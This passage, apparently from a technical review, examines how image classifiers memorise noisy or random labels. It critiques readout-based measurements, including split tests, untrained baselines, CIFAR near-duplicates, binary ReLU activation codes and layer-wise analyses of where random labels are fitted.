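Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) divided a network's own predictions in this way in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the falsely labelled images, but eventually it predicted their false labels. These predictions were the network's own outputs, so the labels could not have been stored in a separate readout. In the worked example, however, the 5,040 extra matches could come from the network, the readout or both.

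### Misleading gaps

The worked example also shows how a small gap between training and test accuracy can hide memorisation. With a readout test accuracy of 82%, the gap is −10.4 points against given labels and 2.2 points against true labels. The readout reproduces 30% of the false labels, but this is not apparent from either gap. Each false label it reproduces raises its accuracy against given labels but counts as an error against true ones, and the correctly labelled images contribute most to both accuracies.

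The accuracy of a linear readout can also be almost unrelated to how much detail about individual images a network retains. Meehan and colleagues used their test with background pieces to compare several self-supervised training methods. Their memorisation score is the difference in accuracy between the network trained on the images and the one that was not, each scored on the 20% of background pieces where its guesses were most confident. The score was 10.0 points for SimCLR and over 30 for Barlow Twins, yet linear readouts reached about 54% to 55% validation accuracy with both. In VICReg, changing the weight on giving different crops similar codes also changed the score considerably, with little effect on the linear readout.

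A large gap between training and test accuracy can come entirely from the readout. Logistic regression on a 512-number code can fit random labels on 500 images even if the network is untrained. It then scores about 10% on new images, a gap of 90 points.

Logistic regression can fit false labels even when the code is somewhat shorter than the number of examples. Liu and colleagues prove this for two classes that form round clouds of points with different centres. At a corruption degree of 40%, their result covers codes with between 0.8 and 1 times as many numbers as there are examples, provided the clouds are narrow enough. The classifier at first gets better at predicting the true classes of the falsely labelled examples, but it eventually fits every false label. A readout stopped early and one fitted to the end can therefore give opposite impressions of the same codes.

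Ketha and Ramaswamy found large effects of this kind in trained networks. They trained networks on true labels, then randomised the labels and fitted a readout to the new ones. Their readout, the minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC), fits a subspace to each class's codes and assigns an image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with its code. At a corruption degree of 80%, 28% of the labels in a ten-class dataset stay correct, so a network that has learned the true labels matches about 28% of the new ones. At the best layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the readout's accuracy was roughly 99%, about 3.6 times the network's. With the same architecture trained on MNIST, the readout's accuracy was only 3% higher than the network's in relative terms.

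Ketha and Ramaswamy describe this as a latent ability of the networks to memorise, and suggest that networks with high test accuracy have less of it. But the networks had never received the new labels, so only the readout could have memorised them. The codes only affected how easily the readout could store those labels. The contrast between CIFAR-10 and MNIST also means that a readout's capacity to memorise can't be worked out from its size alone.

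In *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) trained networks without labels, then fitted simple readouts to the codes. On completely random CIFAR-10 labels, these readouts matched 15% to 25% of the training labels, compared with 10% by chance. The excess is due to memorisation by the readouts, because they were the only part that received labels.

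For partly random labels, Bansal and colleagues define a "memorization gap". Let η be the corruption degree, Train(η) the accuracy on all training images, and NTrain(η) the accuracy on the falsely labelled ones, both against true labels. The memorisation gap is Train(η) − NTrain(η), or zero if that is negative. In the worked example it would be 84.2 − 65.0 = 19.2 points. Bansal and colleagues prove that, for a readout on codes learned without labels,

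memorisation gap ≤ (1/η) × √(C / 2n)

where n is the number of training images and C measures how much the readout's errors reveal about the random changes to the labels. C cannot exceed the information needed to describe the readout, however complex the network is. The proof relies on the labels having no influence on the codes, so it does not cover networks trained on those labels.

Bansal and colleagues use this quantity to bound the ordinary gap between the training and test accuracy of a readout fitted on true labels:

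Train − Test ≤ [Train − Train(η)] + [NTrain(η) − Test] + [Train(η) − NTrain(η)]

Any negative bracket counts as zero. The first bracket is the harm that false labels do to training accuracy, and the last is the memorisation gap. The middle bracket is positive if falsely labelled training images are classified better than test images. Bansal and colleagues expected this to be rare, since a wrong label should not help more than no label. With 5% corruption, the first two brackets were close to zero for most of their CIFAR-10 models, and the memorisation gap was usually the largest of the three.

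A network could give training images codes that neatly separate the classes, but give every other image a code of all zeros. A small linear readout would then have high training accuracy and could store few false labels, yet its test accuracy would be no better than guessing. The network would have memorised which images it was trained on, but no labels. A large gap between training and test accuracy therefore has at least three possible causes: labels stored in the codes, labels stored in the readout, and codes that work only for training images.

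### Splitting the training set

The cleanest way to test whether the network stored labels in its codes is to use fully random labels and a readout that has never received the labels on which it is scored:

1. Draw each training image's label at random, independently of the images and of the other labels.
2. Train the network on all the images with these labels, then store the codes.
3. Divide the training images at random into a fitting part and a scoring part, for example 40,000 and 10,000.
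4. Fit the readout on the codes and given labels of the fitting part.
5. Measure its accuracy on the scoring part against the given labels.

The network was trained on the labels in both parts, but the readout received only those in the fitting part.

To see why this works, suppose that training left no trace of the scoring part's labels in the codes. The readout's predictions then depend only on the images, the fitting part's labels and random choices such as the starting weights. All of these are independent of the scoring part's labels. Whatever class the readout predicts for image j, the label yⱼ is equally likely to be any of the C classes, so

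Pr[prediction for image j = yⱼ] = 1/C

With ten classes and 10,000 scored images, the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000 and standard deviation √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. The expected accuracy is therefore 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A score of 12% would be more than six standard deviations too high, so the supposition would have to be false. The codes would have to contain information about the scoring part's labels, which could only have come from training.

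The proof holds for a readout of any size, because a readout cannot store labels it never receives. It holds even if some images are identical. It does require the researcher to choose the layer and the readout's settings without looking at the scoring part's labels, because the best of 80 independent combinations of layer and k would score about 10.7% by chance. If several augmented copies of an image share one random label, they must all go in the same part, or the readout can learn the label from one copy and apply it to another.

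The network may have memorised labels even if a readout scores near chance. The readout succeeds only if training gave images with the same label something in common that carries over from the images used to fit the readout to those used to score it. An early layer could instead keep every image distinct, with later layers attaching the labels. The codes could also group the images by label in a way that a particular readout can't detect. Applying a readout to the network's output helps check the procedure. If the network fits every random label, the largest of its ten outputs identifies the label, so a suitable readout should score close to 100% there.

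The proof does not hold when the readout is scored on the fitting part, because yⱼ then helps determine the prediction for image j. The prediction and the label are no longer independent, even if the codes contain no information about the label. Letting K-nearest-neighbours find each image's own stored code is a special case of this error.

Leave-one-out scoring and cross-validation both keep the expected accuracy at 1/C, because each prediction uses only other images' labels. Five-fold cross-validation, for example, divides the training set into five parts and scores each one with a readout fitted on the other four. Both methods score every image, but each label also helps to predict others, so the successes are not independent and the binomial standard deviation is only a guide. Repeating the calculation with freshly drawn labels on the same codes gives a better estimate of the chance variation.

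The split also works with partly corrupted labels if the falsely labelled images are counted separately. In the worked example, a scoring part of 10,000 images would contain about 3,600 false labels. If the readout's match rate on these images fell from 30% to about 2%, the memorisation would have come from the readout, whereas a rate still near 30% would mean it came from the codes. The comparison rate is again (1 − a)/9, where a is the share of these 3,600 images that the readout assigns to their true class.

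Scoring a readout on its fitting examples is safe in one case, when it is fitted on true labels and then checked against the false labels in the training set, as in the fourth row of the table of six accuracies. The readout is not fitted on the false labels, and the true label gives no information about which of the nine wrong classes was drawn, so any excess over (1 − a)/9 comes from the network. The test may miss a lot of memorisation, though, because fitting on true labels pushes the readout towards the correct classes.

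### Untrained networks and raw pixels

The accuracy may show that the codes contain class information, but that information may not come from training. The untrained baseline, taken at the same layer with the same labels, measures how much was there before training. The difference between the trained network's accuracy and this baseline is the change due to training, as far as that readout can detect it.

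When the readout is fitted on fully random labels and scored on a separate part of the training set, the untrained baseline should be at chance. A higher score means there is an error, such as copies of an image with the same label appearing in both parts. With true labels, however, the baseline can be above chance, because random weights preserve many of the similarities between images. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, found that readouts on untrained networks had test accuracies well above chance, while the networks themselves were near chance. In some early layers of ResNet-18, at higher degrees of corruption, the untrained baseline exceeded the network's best test accuracy during training. A readout that outperforms its network therefore does not by itself show that training created the information the readout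 uses.

Anagnostidis and colleagues define benign and malign memorisation by comparison with the untrained network. When a network fits random labels perfectly, they call its memorisation "benign" if a readout fitted on true labels does better on its codes than on the untrained network's codes, and "malign" otherwise. Memorisation can therefore be malign even when the trained network's codes separate the true classes much better than chance, if the untrained network's codes separated them at least as well.

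Subtracting the baseline is a less reliable way to remove the readout's own memory from a training accuracy. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's true labels and fitted a readout to random labels for the same images. The readout reached about 70% accuracy on the images used for fitting when it was given the trained network's codes, while a readout on the random starting weights failed to fit the labels. Training had made the images' codes easier for the readout to tell apart, but the random labels had not influenced the network's weights. Subtracting the baseline would attribute this improvement to stored random labels, whereas a readout scored on images not used for fitting would be expected to stay at chance.

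For a fair comparison, the researcher should choose the readout's settings separately for the trained and untrained codes, using the same procedure, because the best penalty for one may be a poor choice for the other. An untrained network's stored batch normalisation averages are only default values, but the researcher can set them by passing the training images through the network, without changing its weights.

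A raw-pixel baseline fits the readout directly to the image's colour values. Ketha and Ramaswamy used the preprocessed input of their fully connected networks as this baseline, and found that later layers often gave better accuracy on true labels. If the readout is less accurate on the trained network's codes than on the pixels, the network has lost class information or moved it into a form that the readout cannot use. If it is more accurate on the trained codes than on the pixels, but no more accurate than on an untrained network's codes, the improvement comes from the architecture rather than the training.

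A linear readout of raw pixels has more parameters than a linear readout of the hidden layer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a readout for ten classes has 30,730 parameters, compared with 5,130 for a 512-number code. The larger readout can store more labels, which can raise its accuracy on the images used to fit it. Using an untrained network as the baseline avoids this problem because its codes are the same length as the trained network's.

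### Repeated runs

The split test can establish that a single network stored labels in its codes. Measuring how much a training procedure causes this in general requires several networks with different starting weights, batch orders and random labels. The 0.3-point standard deviation calculated above covers only chance variation in the scoring part's labels. It doesn't include differences between networks, which scoring more images will not reduce.

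In both papers, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained three networks for each condition and plotted the range of results. Three runs can reveal a large effect but leave a small one uncertain. Suppose a layer's accuracy is 1, 2 and 4 points above its untrained baseline in three runs. The average difference is 2.3 points, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 6.1. Comparing each trained network with its own starting weights is best because it cancels some of the variation between runs.

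The meaning of a confidence interval also depends on which part of the experiment is repeated. In one comparison, Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated only the readout calculation, using five random seeds on a single trained network. Their confidence intervals measure the stability of the readout and could be very narrow even if another network would have given a quite different result.

### Near-duplicates

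Test accuracy is supposed to measure performance on new images, but some test images are nearly identical to training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a small convolutional network on the training images, scaled its codes to the same length, and used them to find the training image nearest to each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, closest first, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. The duplicates included altered versions of the same photograph, such as versions with shifted colours, and different photographs that were hard to tell apart.

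Barz and Denzler found that 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set. Another 39 and 104 were duplicates within the test set, which brings the totals to the 3.3% and 10% in their abstract. They mention that another group put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, so the count depends on how similar two images must be to qualify as duplicates.

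Networks classified these duplicates far more accurately than other test images. ResNet-110, for instance, had an error of 0% on the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 ones, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source and called the new test sets ciFAIR. Across six architectures, the error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 for CIFAR-100, and their ranking hardly changed.

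Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, has the same problem. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of its test images for being too similar to training images, and the accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. To find duplicates in CIFAR, *Datamodels* (2022) selected candidate pairs using estimates of how individual training images affect a network's predictions, then asked crowdworkers whether the two images showed exactly the same object. This method does not rely on distances between codes, which could miss a duplicate if the network places the two images far apart.

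Duplicates usually raise test accuracy when the training labels are true, but false labels can reverse the effect. K-nearest-neighbours with k = 1 gives a test image the label of its duplicate if the duplicate's code is the nearest one stored. At a corruption degree of 40%, this label is false 36% of the time, so the readout would misclassify about 103 of the 286 affected CIFAR-10 images, lowering test accuracy by about one point. With a larger k, other neighbours could outvote the false label. Reporting accuracy on both ciFAIR and the original test set shows how much the duplicates affect a given readout's accuracy.

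Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within the training set, because they wanted to compare networks on test images. These duplicates matter when a researcher splits the training set and scores the readout against true labels, since one copy may be used to fit the readout and the other to score it. They do no harm when the labels are fully random and each image's label was drawn separately, because one copy's label then does not help predict the other's.

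## Binary activation codes as a test case

A binary code records only whether each ReLU unit is on or off and discards the size of its activation. He and colleagues fitted all three readouts to such codes and found that the codes still carry most of the information about the class. They also found that almost every training image had its own code. An untrained network can produce unique codes too, so uniqueness alone does not show memorisation.

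He and colleagues describe a trained classifier as a hash encoder, a function that turns each item into a short code for finding it again. Their networks were ordinary image classifiers, whereas other researchers had trained networks specifically to produce such codes. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the study only as a 2021 preprint.

### How ReLU units divide the inputs

Take a network with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units that compute these sums:

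z₁ = x₁ − 2, z₂ = x₂ − 2, z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 7

Each unit switches on or off at the line where its sum is zero, and the three lines cut the plane into seven regions. Three bits allow eight codes, but 001 never occurs, because two numbers below 2 cannot add up to more than 7. Within a region the same units stay on, so the network's output follows a single linear formula, which is why these are called linear regions. In the region with code 100, for example, the output is a constant plus a multiple of x₁ − 2.

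| Input | Position | Sums | Activations | Binary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | −1, −1, −5 | 0, 0, 0 | 000 |
| Q | (3, 1) | 1, −1, −3 | 1, 0, 0 | 100 |
| R | (3, 3) | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 | 110 |
| S | (5, 5) | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 111 |
| T | (9, 9) | 7, 7, 11 | 7, 7, 11 | 111 |

The Hamming distance between two binary codes is the number of positions in which they differ. It is 1 between P and Q, 2 between P and R, 3 between P and S, and 0 between S and T. Chaudhari and Moura (2026) explain in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* that, with one hidden layer, this distance equals the number of unit boundaries crossed by the straight line between the two inputs. Hamming distance can differ greatly from the ordinary distance between inputs. S and T are 5.7 apart and share a code, while the points (1.9, 1) and (2.1, 1) are 0.2 apart and have different codes.

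In deeper networks, the boundaries bend. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) starts with a network of three first-layer units and adds a fourth unit in a second layer. The new unit's boundary changes direction wherever it meets a first-layer boundary. It splits six of the seven existing regions in two, for a total of 13. The activation codes of neighbouring regions still differ in exactly one unit.

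A straight path can cross a bent boundary twice, and the second crossing returns the bit to its old value. The Hamming distance between the codes at the two ends of the path may then be smaller than the number of crossings. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates two regions whose codes are closer to each other than to the code of a region between them.

*ReLU Code Space* (2020) had already used these distances to find neighbouring regions, and reported first experiments on MNIST. The approach is not limited to ReLU units. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) points out that several smooth activation functions, including the GELU, approximate piecewise linear functions.

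### The redundancy ratio

To measure how many images share a code, He and colleagues define the redundancy ratio. If n images fall into m different linear regions, then

redundancy ratio = (n − m)/n

Suppose three of ten images share one code, two share another, and the other five each have their own. The ten images occupy seven regions, so the ratio is (10 − 7)/10 = 0.3. In their conclusion, He and colleagues describe the ratio as the proportion of images that share a code with others, but in this example that proportion is 0.5.

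A lookup table that stores the most common label for each code gets at least one image per region right, so its error on those n images can't exceed the redundancy ratio, whatever the labels are. If the ratio is near zero, the table can reproduce almost any labels, true or random. K-nearest-neighbours can do the same with k = 1 if each image's own code is included.

Width limits the number of codes. A hidden layer of three units has at most eight codes, so the ratio on the 60,000 MNIST training images is at least 0.9998. Sixteen units allow 65,536 codes, enough in principle for every image to have its own. He and colleagues found a ratio of nearly 1 in their narrowest MNIST networks and almost zero in the wide ones. Their narrowest CIFAR-10 networks had five layers of ten units, or 50 bits in all, and a ratio of only about 0.1 on training images and 0.04 on test images.

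That difference could come from sample size alone, so it does not show that the network treats training images differently from test images. CIFAR-10 has five times as many training images as test images, and putting more images into the same regions tends to make more of them share a code. A fair comparison would use a random 10,000 of the training images, to match the test set.

### Accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10

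The convolutional networks gave the following accuracies. The MNIST figures come from the study's main table, and the CIFAR-10 figures come from a second table, where He and colleagues compare the accuracy of logistic regression with each network's own test accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | K-means | K-nearest-neighbours | Logistic regression | Network's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VGG-18 | 99.95% | 99.33% | – | – |
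| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 98.96% | 99.32% | – | – |
| MNIST | ResNet-34 | 99.66% | 99.49% | – | – |
| MNIST | ResNeXt-26 | 98.31% | 99.24% | – | – |
| MNIST | DenseNet-28 | 69.87% | 98.59% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | – | – | 92.19% | 91.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | – | – | 89.55% | 90.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | – | – | 88.76% | 90.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | – | – | 89.05% | 90.45% |

Logistic regression scored 0.8 points above VGG-19 and between 0.9 and 1.7 points below the three ResNets. Removing the sizes of the activations therefore lowered its accuracy very little. This is the study's most useful result, provided the readout accuracies were measured on test images, as seems likely from the comparison.

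The same readout could be a poor measure of memorisation on training images. He and colleagues define the binary code over all the ReLU units in a network. Based on their list of layer sizes, VGG-19 has about 246,000 such units, nearly five times the number of training images, so a linear readout could fit any labels for those images if their codes are linearly independent.

The MNIST figures are harder to interpret because He and colleagues do not say what value of k they used or whether they measured accuracy on training or test images. If they used training images, counting each image as its own neighbour could have inflated the k-nearest-neighbours accuracies.

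Another problem is that K-means was more accurate than K-nearest-neighbours for VGG-18 and ResNet-34, even though it forms its clusters without labels. In wide fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, K-means scored about 70%, while the other two readouts and the networks scored about 50%. These results make sense if K-means is scored only on its purest cluster, as the earlier discussion of cluster naming suggested.

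The description of the method leaves unclear which images each accuracy covers. The scores could instead come from a majority vote over all the clusters, but K-means would then have beaten logistic regression by 20 points on the same codes. If the score covers only the purest cluster, DenseNet-28's 69.87% means that even in that cluster about three in ten images were the wrong digit.

### Width, training time and the amount of data

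To study the effect of width, He and colleagues trained 115 fully connected networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, with widths from 3 to 100. On CIFAR-10 they trained 200 networks with five hidden layers and widths from 10 to 200. On MNIST, readout test accuracy rose with width from about 25% to around 70% for K-means and above 90% for the nearest-neighbour and linear readouts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the smallest width was between 32% and 45%.

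They also measured the size of the linear regions. For each of 600 test images, they drew a line in a random direction and measured the longest stretch of it inside the image's region. The average length fell as the networks became wider, so wider networks divided the space around the images more finely.

The partition seemed much coarser away from real images. The redundancy ratio of networks trained on MNIST was above 0.8 on random inputs. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant regions largely unchanged.

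However, the random inputs came from a ball of radius 1, and MNIST images lie much further from the origin. For example, a digit with 100 fully white pixels has length 10 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Near the origin, a unit's constant often determines whether the unit is on, and this alone can give many inputs there the same code. Random images with the same lengths as the digits would have been a better test, although He and colleagues call the two scales comparable.

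The experiments on training time cover 810 models. This number matches 55 training runs measured at 14 or 15 points each, so most of the "models" are the same networks at different stages of training. As training went on, the redundancy ratio fell and the test accuracy of all three readouts rose.

The ratio was nevertheless almost zero in untrained MNIST networks. If it then fell steadily from the first measurement, taken after one pass through the data, either the first pass made many images share codes and later training gave them separate codes again, or the ratio was so low throughout that the fall hardly matters.

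To test the effect of sample size, He and colleagues trained 690 networks on between 10 and 60,000 MNIST images or between 10 and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They kept the number of weight updates fixed, so that networks with more data did not also train for longer. With more training images, K-means accuracy rose from 20% to 40%, K-nearest-neighbours from 10% to 45% and logistic regression from 15% to 45%. They don't name the dataset for these results, but the low final accuracies fit CIFAR-10. The 40% for K-means is far below the 70% in the width experiment. Narrower networks may explain part of the difference, as the sample-size experiment only used widths up to 80.

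More training data also lowered the redundancy ratio on test images, and this comparison is fair because the number of test images stayed the same. The result suggests that networks trained on more data divide the region around real images more finely, including around images that were not in the training set. Memorising individual training images would not by itself explain this.

He and colleagues added batch normalisation, weight decay or gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each weight update) to 345 MNIST networks and found that each form of regularisation had a smaller effect than width, training time or sample size.

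### Codes layer by layer

He and colleagues compared the layers of CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 40 units each. The first layer gave almost every image its own code, but its readouts were relatively inaccurate. In later layers, more images shared codes and the readouts became more accurate. Readouts from the last hidden layer alone were about as accurate as those from all five together.

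The unique codes and the good accuracies in these networks therefore come mostly from different layers. When a binary code covers several layers, two images share it only if their codes match in every layer, so adding a layer can never increase the redundancy ratio. The first layer has almost no shared codes, so the ratio for the whole network must be close to zero regardless of the later layers.

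Adding layers to the code from first to last gradually improved the readouts' accuracy, but adding them from last to first did not. He et al. take the growing number of shared codes as a sign of good generalisation, since later layers gather the images into fewer regions. The results fit a network that discards differences between individual images as it separates the classes. They do not rule out memorisation in the later layers, because a network could also move an image of a frog mislabelled as a truck into a region full of truck images.

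### Three regimes with unknown boundaries

He and colleagues combine these results in a chart with three regimes. In the under-expressive regime, many images share codes and the readouts do badly, but larger networks, longer training and more data reduce the sharing and improve the readouts. In the sufficiently expressive regime, almost no images share codes, the accuracies are fairly good, and further increases make little difference. In the critically expressive regime between them, the measurements still change considerably, but their correlations with network size, training time and amount of data become insignificant.

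The thresholds between the regimes are still unknown. For now, the chart can describe a network only after it has been measured, and can't predict how wide a new network must be or how long it must train to reach a given regime. The chart also leaves out label memorisation, so two networks could both belong to the sufficiently expressive regime even if one had stored thousands of false labels and the other none.

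### Unique codes in an untrained network

Chaudhari and Moura give a formula that explains why random weights are enough to produce unique codes. They study networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn from a normal distribution. Let φ be the angle between two inputs, each extended by one constant entry to account for the unit's own constant. Each unit is on for one input and off for the other with probability φ/π. Because the units' weights are independent, the probability that a layer of w units gives both inputs the same code is

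Pr[same code] = (1 − φ/π)^w

Two images 60° apart differ in a third of their bits on average. With 50 units, the probability that they share a code is (2/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.6 in a billion. The 60,000 MNIST training images form about 1.8 billion pairs, so if every pair were 60° apart, only about three would share a code. More similar images would share codes more often, since at 30° the probability is about 1 in 9,100. This estimate agrees with the near-zero ratio that He and colleagues found before training.

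*DAS* (2022) uses the same property to choose between network architectures without training them. It scores each architecture by the Hamming distances between the codes of a batch of inputs, on the premise that an architecture that separates inputs well is more likely to reach high accuracy after training. Because the networks are untrained, these distances cannot reflect memorisation.

He and colleagues recognise that unique codes alone are not enough. They say that readout accuracy is poor in an untrained network because its outputs are meaningless, but a readout is fitted directly to the codes and does not use those outputs. At random initialisation, the Hamming distance between two codes roughly tracks the angle between their images. With 50 units and an angle of 60°, the angle estimated from the codes has a standard deviation of about 12°, so the estimate is rough but still informative.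 Ketha and Ramaswamy's untrained baselines for ordinary codes were well above chance, but He and colleagues report no such baseline figures for binary codes.

### Memorised labels and the binary code

A network can also memorise labels without giving each image its own binary code. In the three-unit example, S and T share the code 111, but their activations are (3, 3, 3) and (7, 7, 11). An output layer can easily separate them and give them different labels, but a readout of the binary codes can't tell them apart, so it may miss labels that the network has memorised.

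Unique codes also don't guarantee that a linear readout can fit arbitrary labels. The codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 are all different, yet no straight line separates 00 and 11 from 01 and 10. Chaudhari and Moura prove a related result for networks in which only the hidden units' biases change during training. As long as the binary codes stay the same, such a network can fit every possible set of target values only if the training codes are linearly independent. For 50,000 images, linear independence requires at least 50,000 hidden units, although 16 bits are enough to give each image a different code.

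Chaudhari and Moura trained such networks on 30 inputs with a smooth target function. With 256 hidden units, 12.5% of the bits in an input's code changed during training. With 16,384 units, only 1.4% changed, although the final training error was much smaller. The proportion was about the same for test and training inputs. This is a small, artificial problem without random labels, but it shows that a network can fit its training data very closely while its binary codes barely change.

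The experiments with false labels could have tested memorisation more directly. He and colleagues gave 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST training images random labels, then trained networks with one hidden layer. They found that the codes remained fairly distinct and the readouts fairly accurate, though somewhat less so than with clean labels. Their graphs show the readouts' test accuracy, which measures how much the false labels harmed the separation of the true classes. They do not report how many false labels the networks fitted or how many the readouts recovered from the codes.

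They also tried to train networks on images made of random pixels, where good accuracy would have required memorisation, but the training failed. A network with 100 hidden units went from 10.92% training accuracy to 11.24% after 500 passes, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The larger networks of Zhang and colleagues had fitted random labels even on noise images, so the failure probably reflects the network's size or training settings.

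He et al. treat the redundancy ratio and the readout accuracies together as a measure of expressivity, or how finely and usefully a network can divide its inputs. They do not present these scores as measurements of memorisation. To detect stored labels with binary codes, a researcher would need to apply the split test with random labels to each layer.

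## Finding the layers where random labels are fitted

After a network has fitted random labels, researchers can apply a readout to each hidden layer and find the first layer where it recovers those labels. In early experiments, readouts recovered the labels only in the last few layers, and the view that memorising happens there became common. Later experiments changed the weights of chosen layers instead of reading their activations, and often pointed to earlier layers or to no particular layer.

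### Nearest neighbours at every depth

The readouts that Cohen and colleagues fitted to the last hidden layer, including K-nearest-neighbours with k = 30, matched the test accuracy of the networks themselves. The networks were a Wide-ResNet (a deep convolutional network), LeNet (a small, early one) and a perceptron with a hidden layer of 640 units, each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But two classifiers can be equally accurate and still get different images wrong, so Cohen and colleagues also measured agreement directly:

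P_SAME(M) = Pr[f_M(s) = f_DNN(s)]

This is the share of images s for which the readout M and the network predict the same class. For K-nearest-neighbours, this share rose during training and approached 1 in the deepest network.

A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities behind the predictions:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the readout's probability for class i and qᵢ is the network's. If 24 of an image's 30 neighbours are labelled "frog" and 6 are labelled "truck", p is (0.8, 0.2). The divergence is then 0 if the network gives the same probabilities, and about 0.19 if it gives both classes 0.5.

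With true labels, the divergence followed the same course on training and test images. With random labels, around the time the network first classified every training image correctly, the divergence began to fall towards zero on training images and rise to a constant level on test images. This split was clear for K-nearest-neighbours but appeared only sometimes for the linear readouts. It also appeared with true labels when Cohen and colleagues forced the network to overfit by using a small training set and no augmentation or weight decay.

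They then fitted the readouts at every layer of the Wide-ResNet. Accuracy improved gradually with depth when the network was trained on true labels, but when it was trained on random labels, the readouts matched the training images' given labels only in the last layers. Becker and colleagues instead attached random labels to the images after their network had been trained, so those labels had not affected its weights.

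Cohen and colleagues do not say whether a training image could be one of its own 30 neighbours. If it could, accuracy would be about 20% instead of 10% on ten classes, and about 8% instead of 1% on CIFAR-100, even at layers with no trace of the labels. This error would be about the same size at every layer, so it cannot explain a sudden rise near the output. It cannot explain the divergence result either. Once the network is almost certain of an image's given label, the divergence can approach zero only if nearly all 30 neighbours have that label, and the image itself supplies at most one of them. This assumes that p is the share of votes, which is the usual choice. The network had therefore moved images with the same random label close together by the last hidden layer.

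The curves for the linear readouts are harder to interpret because a linear readout's capacity to memorise depends on the length of the code, which changes from layer to layer.

*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) disputes the comparison between networks and K-nearest-neighbours. A training set and a value of k determine a single K-nearest-neighbours model, whereas networks learn true labels in one way but can memorise random ones in many.

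### Useful codes from random labels

Anagnostidis and colleagues trained a network on random labels to see what happens to the true classes during training. They fitted K-nearest-neighbours with k = 20 to the network's codes for the training images and the true labels of those images, then measured accuracy on test images. Their networks consist of an encoder and a projector. The encoder is a standard convolutional network, such as ResNet18, without its final layer, and its output is called the embedding. The projector, a network with one hidden layer, turns the embedding into a prediction.

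The first experiment used CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Anagnostidis and colleagues give these accuracies for ResNet18:

| Layer | Untrained | After training on random labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 36.9% | 34.3% | −2.6 |
| Layer 2 | 36.4% | 33.5% | −2.9 |
| Layer 3 | 36.5% | 30.4% | −6.1 |
| Layer 4 | 36.2% | 14.9% | −21.3 |
| Embedding | 40.2% | 12.4% | −27.8 |
| Projector, hidden layer | 38.4% | 10.5% | −27.9 |
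| Output | 24.2% | 10.5% | −13.7 |

"Layers" 1 to 4 are the four main stages of ResNet18, each with several convolutions. The first three stages kept most of the class information found in an untrained network, and the later layers lost nearly all of it. Some of this loss is specific to the K-nearest-neighbours readout, since a linear readout of the embedding reached 29.8%, compared with 43.8% on an untrained network.

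Adding augmentation changed the result completely. Every image was altered differently in each pass through the data but kept the same random label. Training also used mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. All the trained networks fitted their training labels perfectly. The next table gives K-nearest-neighbours accuracy at the embedding.

| Dataset | Encoder | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels | True labels, augmented |
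|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 44.3% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 83.0% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 18.9% | 6.0% | 46.4% | 51.2% | 59.0% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| TinyImageNet | VGG11 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 29.4% | 34.6% | 43.8% |

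Anagnostidis and colleagues call memorisation benign if a readout does better on the trained encoder than on the untrained one, and malign otherwise. By this definition, memorisation was malign without augmentation and benign with augmentation, but the classification can depend on the readout. For ResNet18 on TinyImageNet without augmentation, a linear readout scored 3.7% before training and 4.7% after, which would count as benign.

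Anagnostidis and colleagues also fitted K-nearest-neighbours to the random labels at each layer of the augmented ResNet18 and scored it on training images. Accuracy stayed at chance throughout the encoder and rose sharply in the projector, whereas accuracy on the true classes reached 76% at the embedding and fell to chance in the projector. The chance-level scores in the encoder suggest that they excluded each image from its own neighbours, since including it would have given about 22%.

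This is the clearest separation of memorised labels from class information in any of these experiments, but the architecture may have encouraged it. The projector's hidden layer has 65,536 units, so with an embedding of 512 numbers it needs about 34 million weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole ResNet18 encoder. Training also failed when the projector was too small. A network without such a large block near its output might fit the labels elsewhere.

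### The capacity explanation

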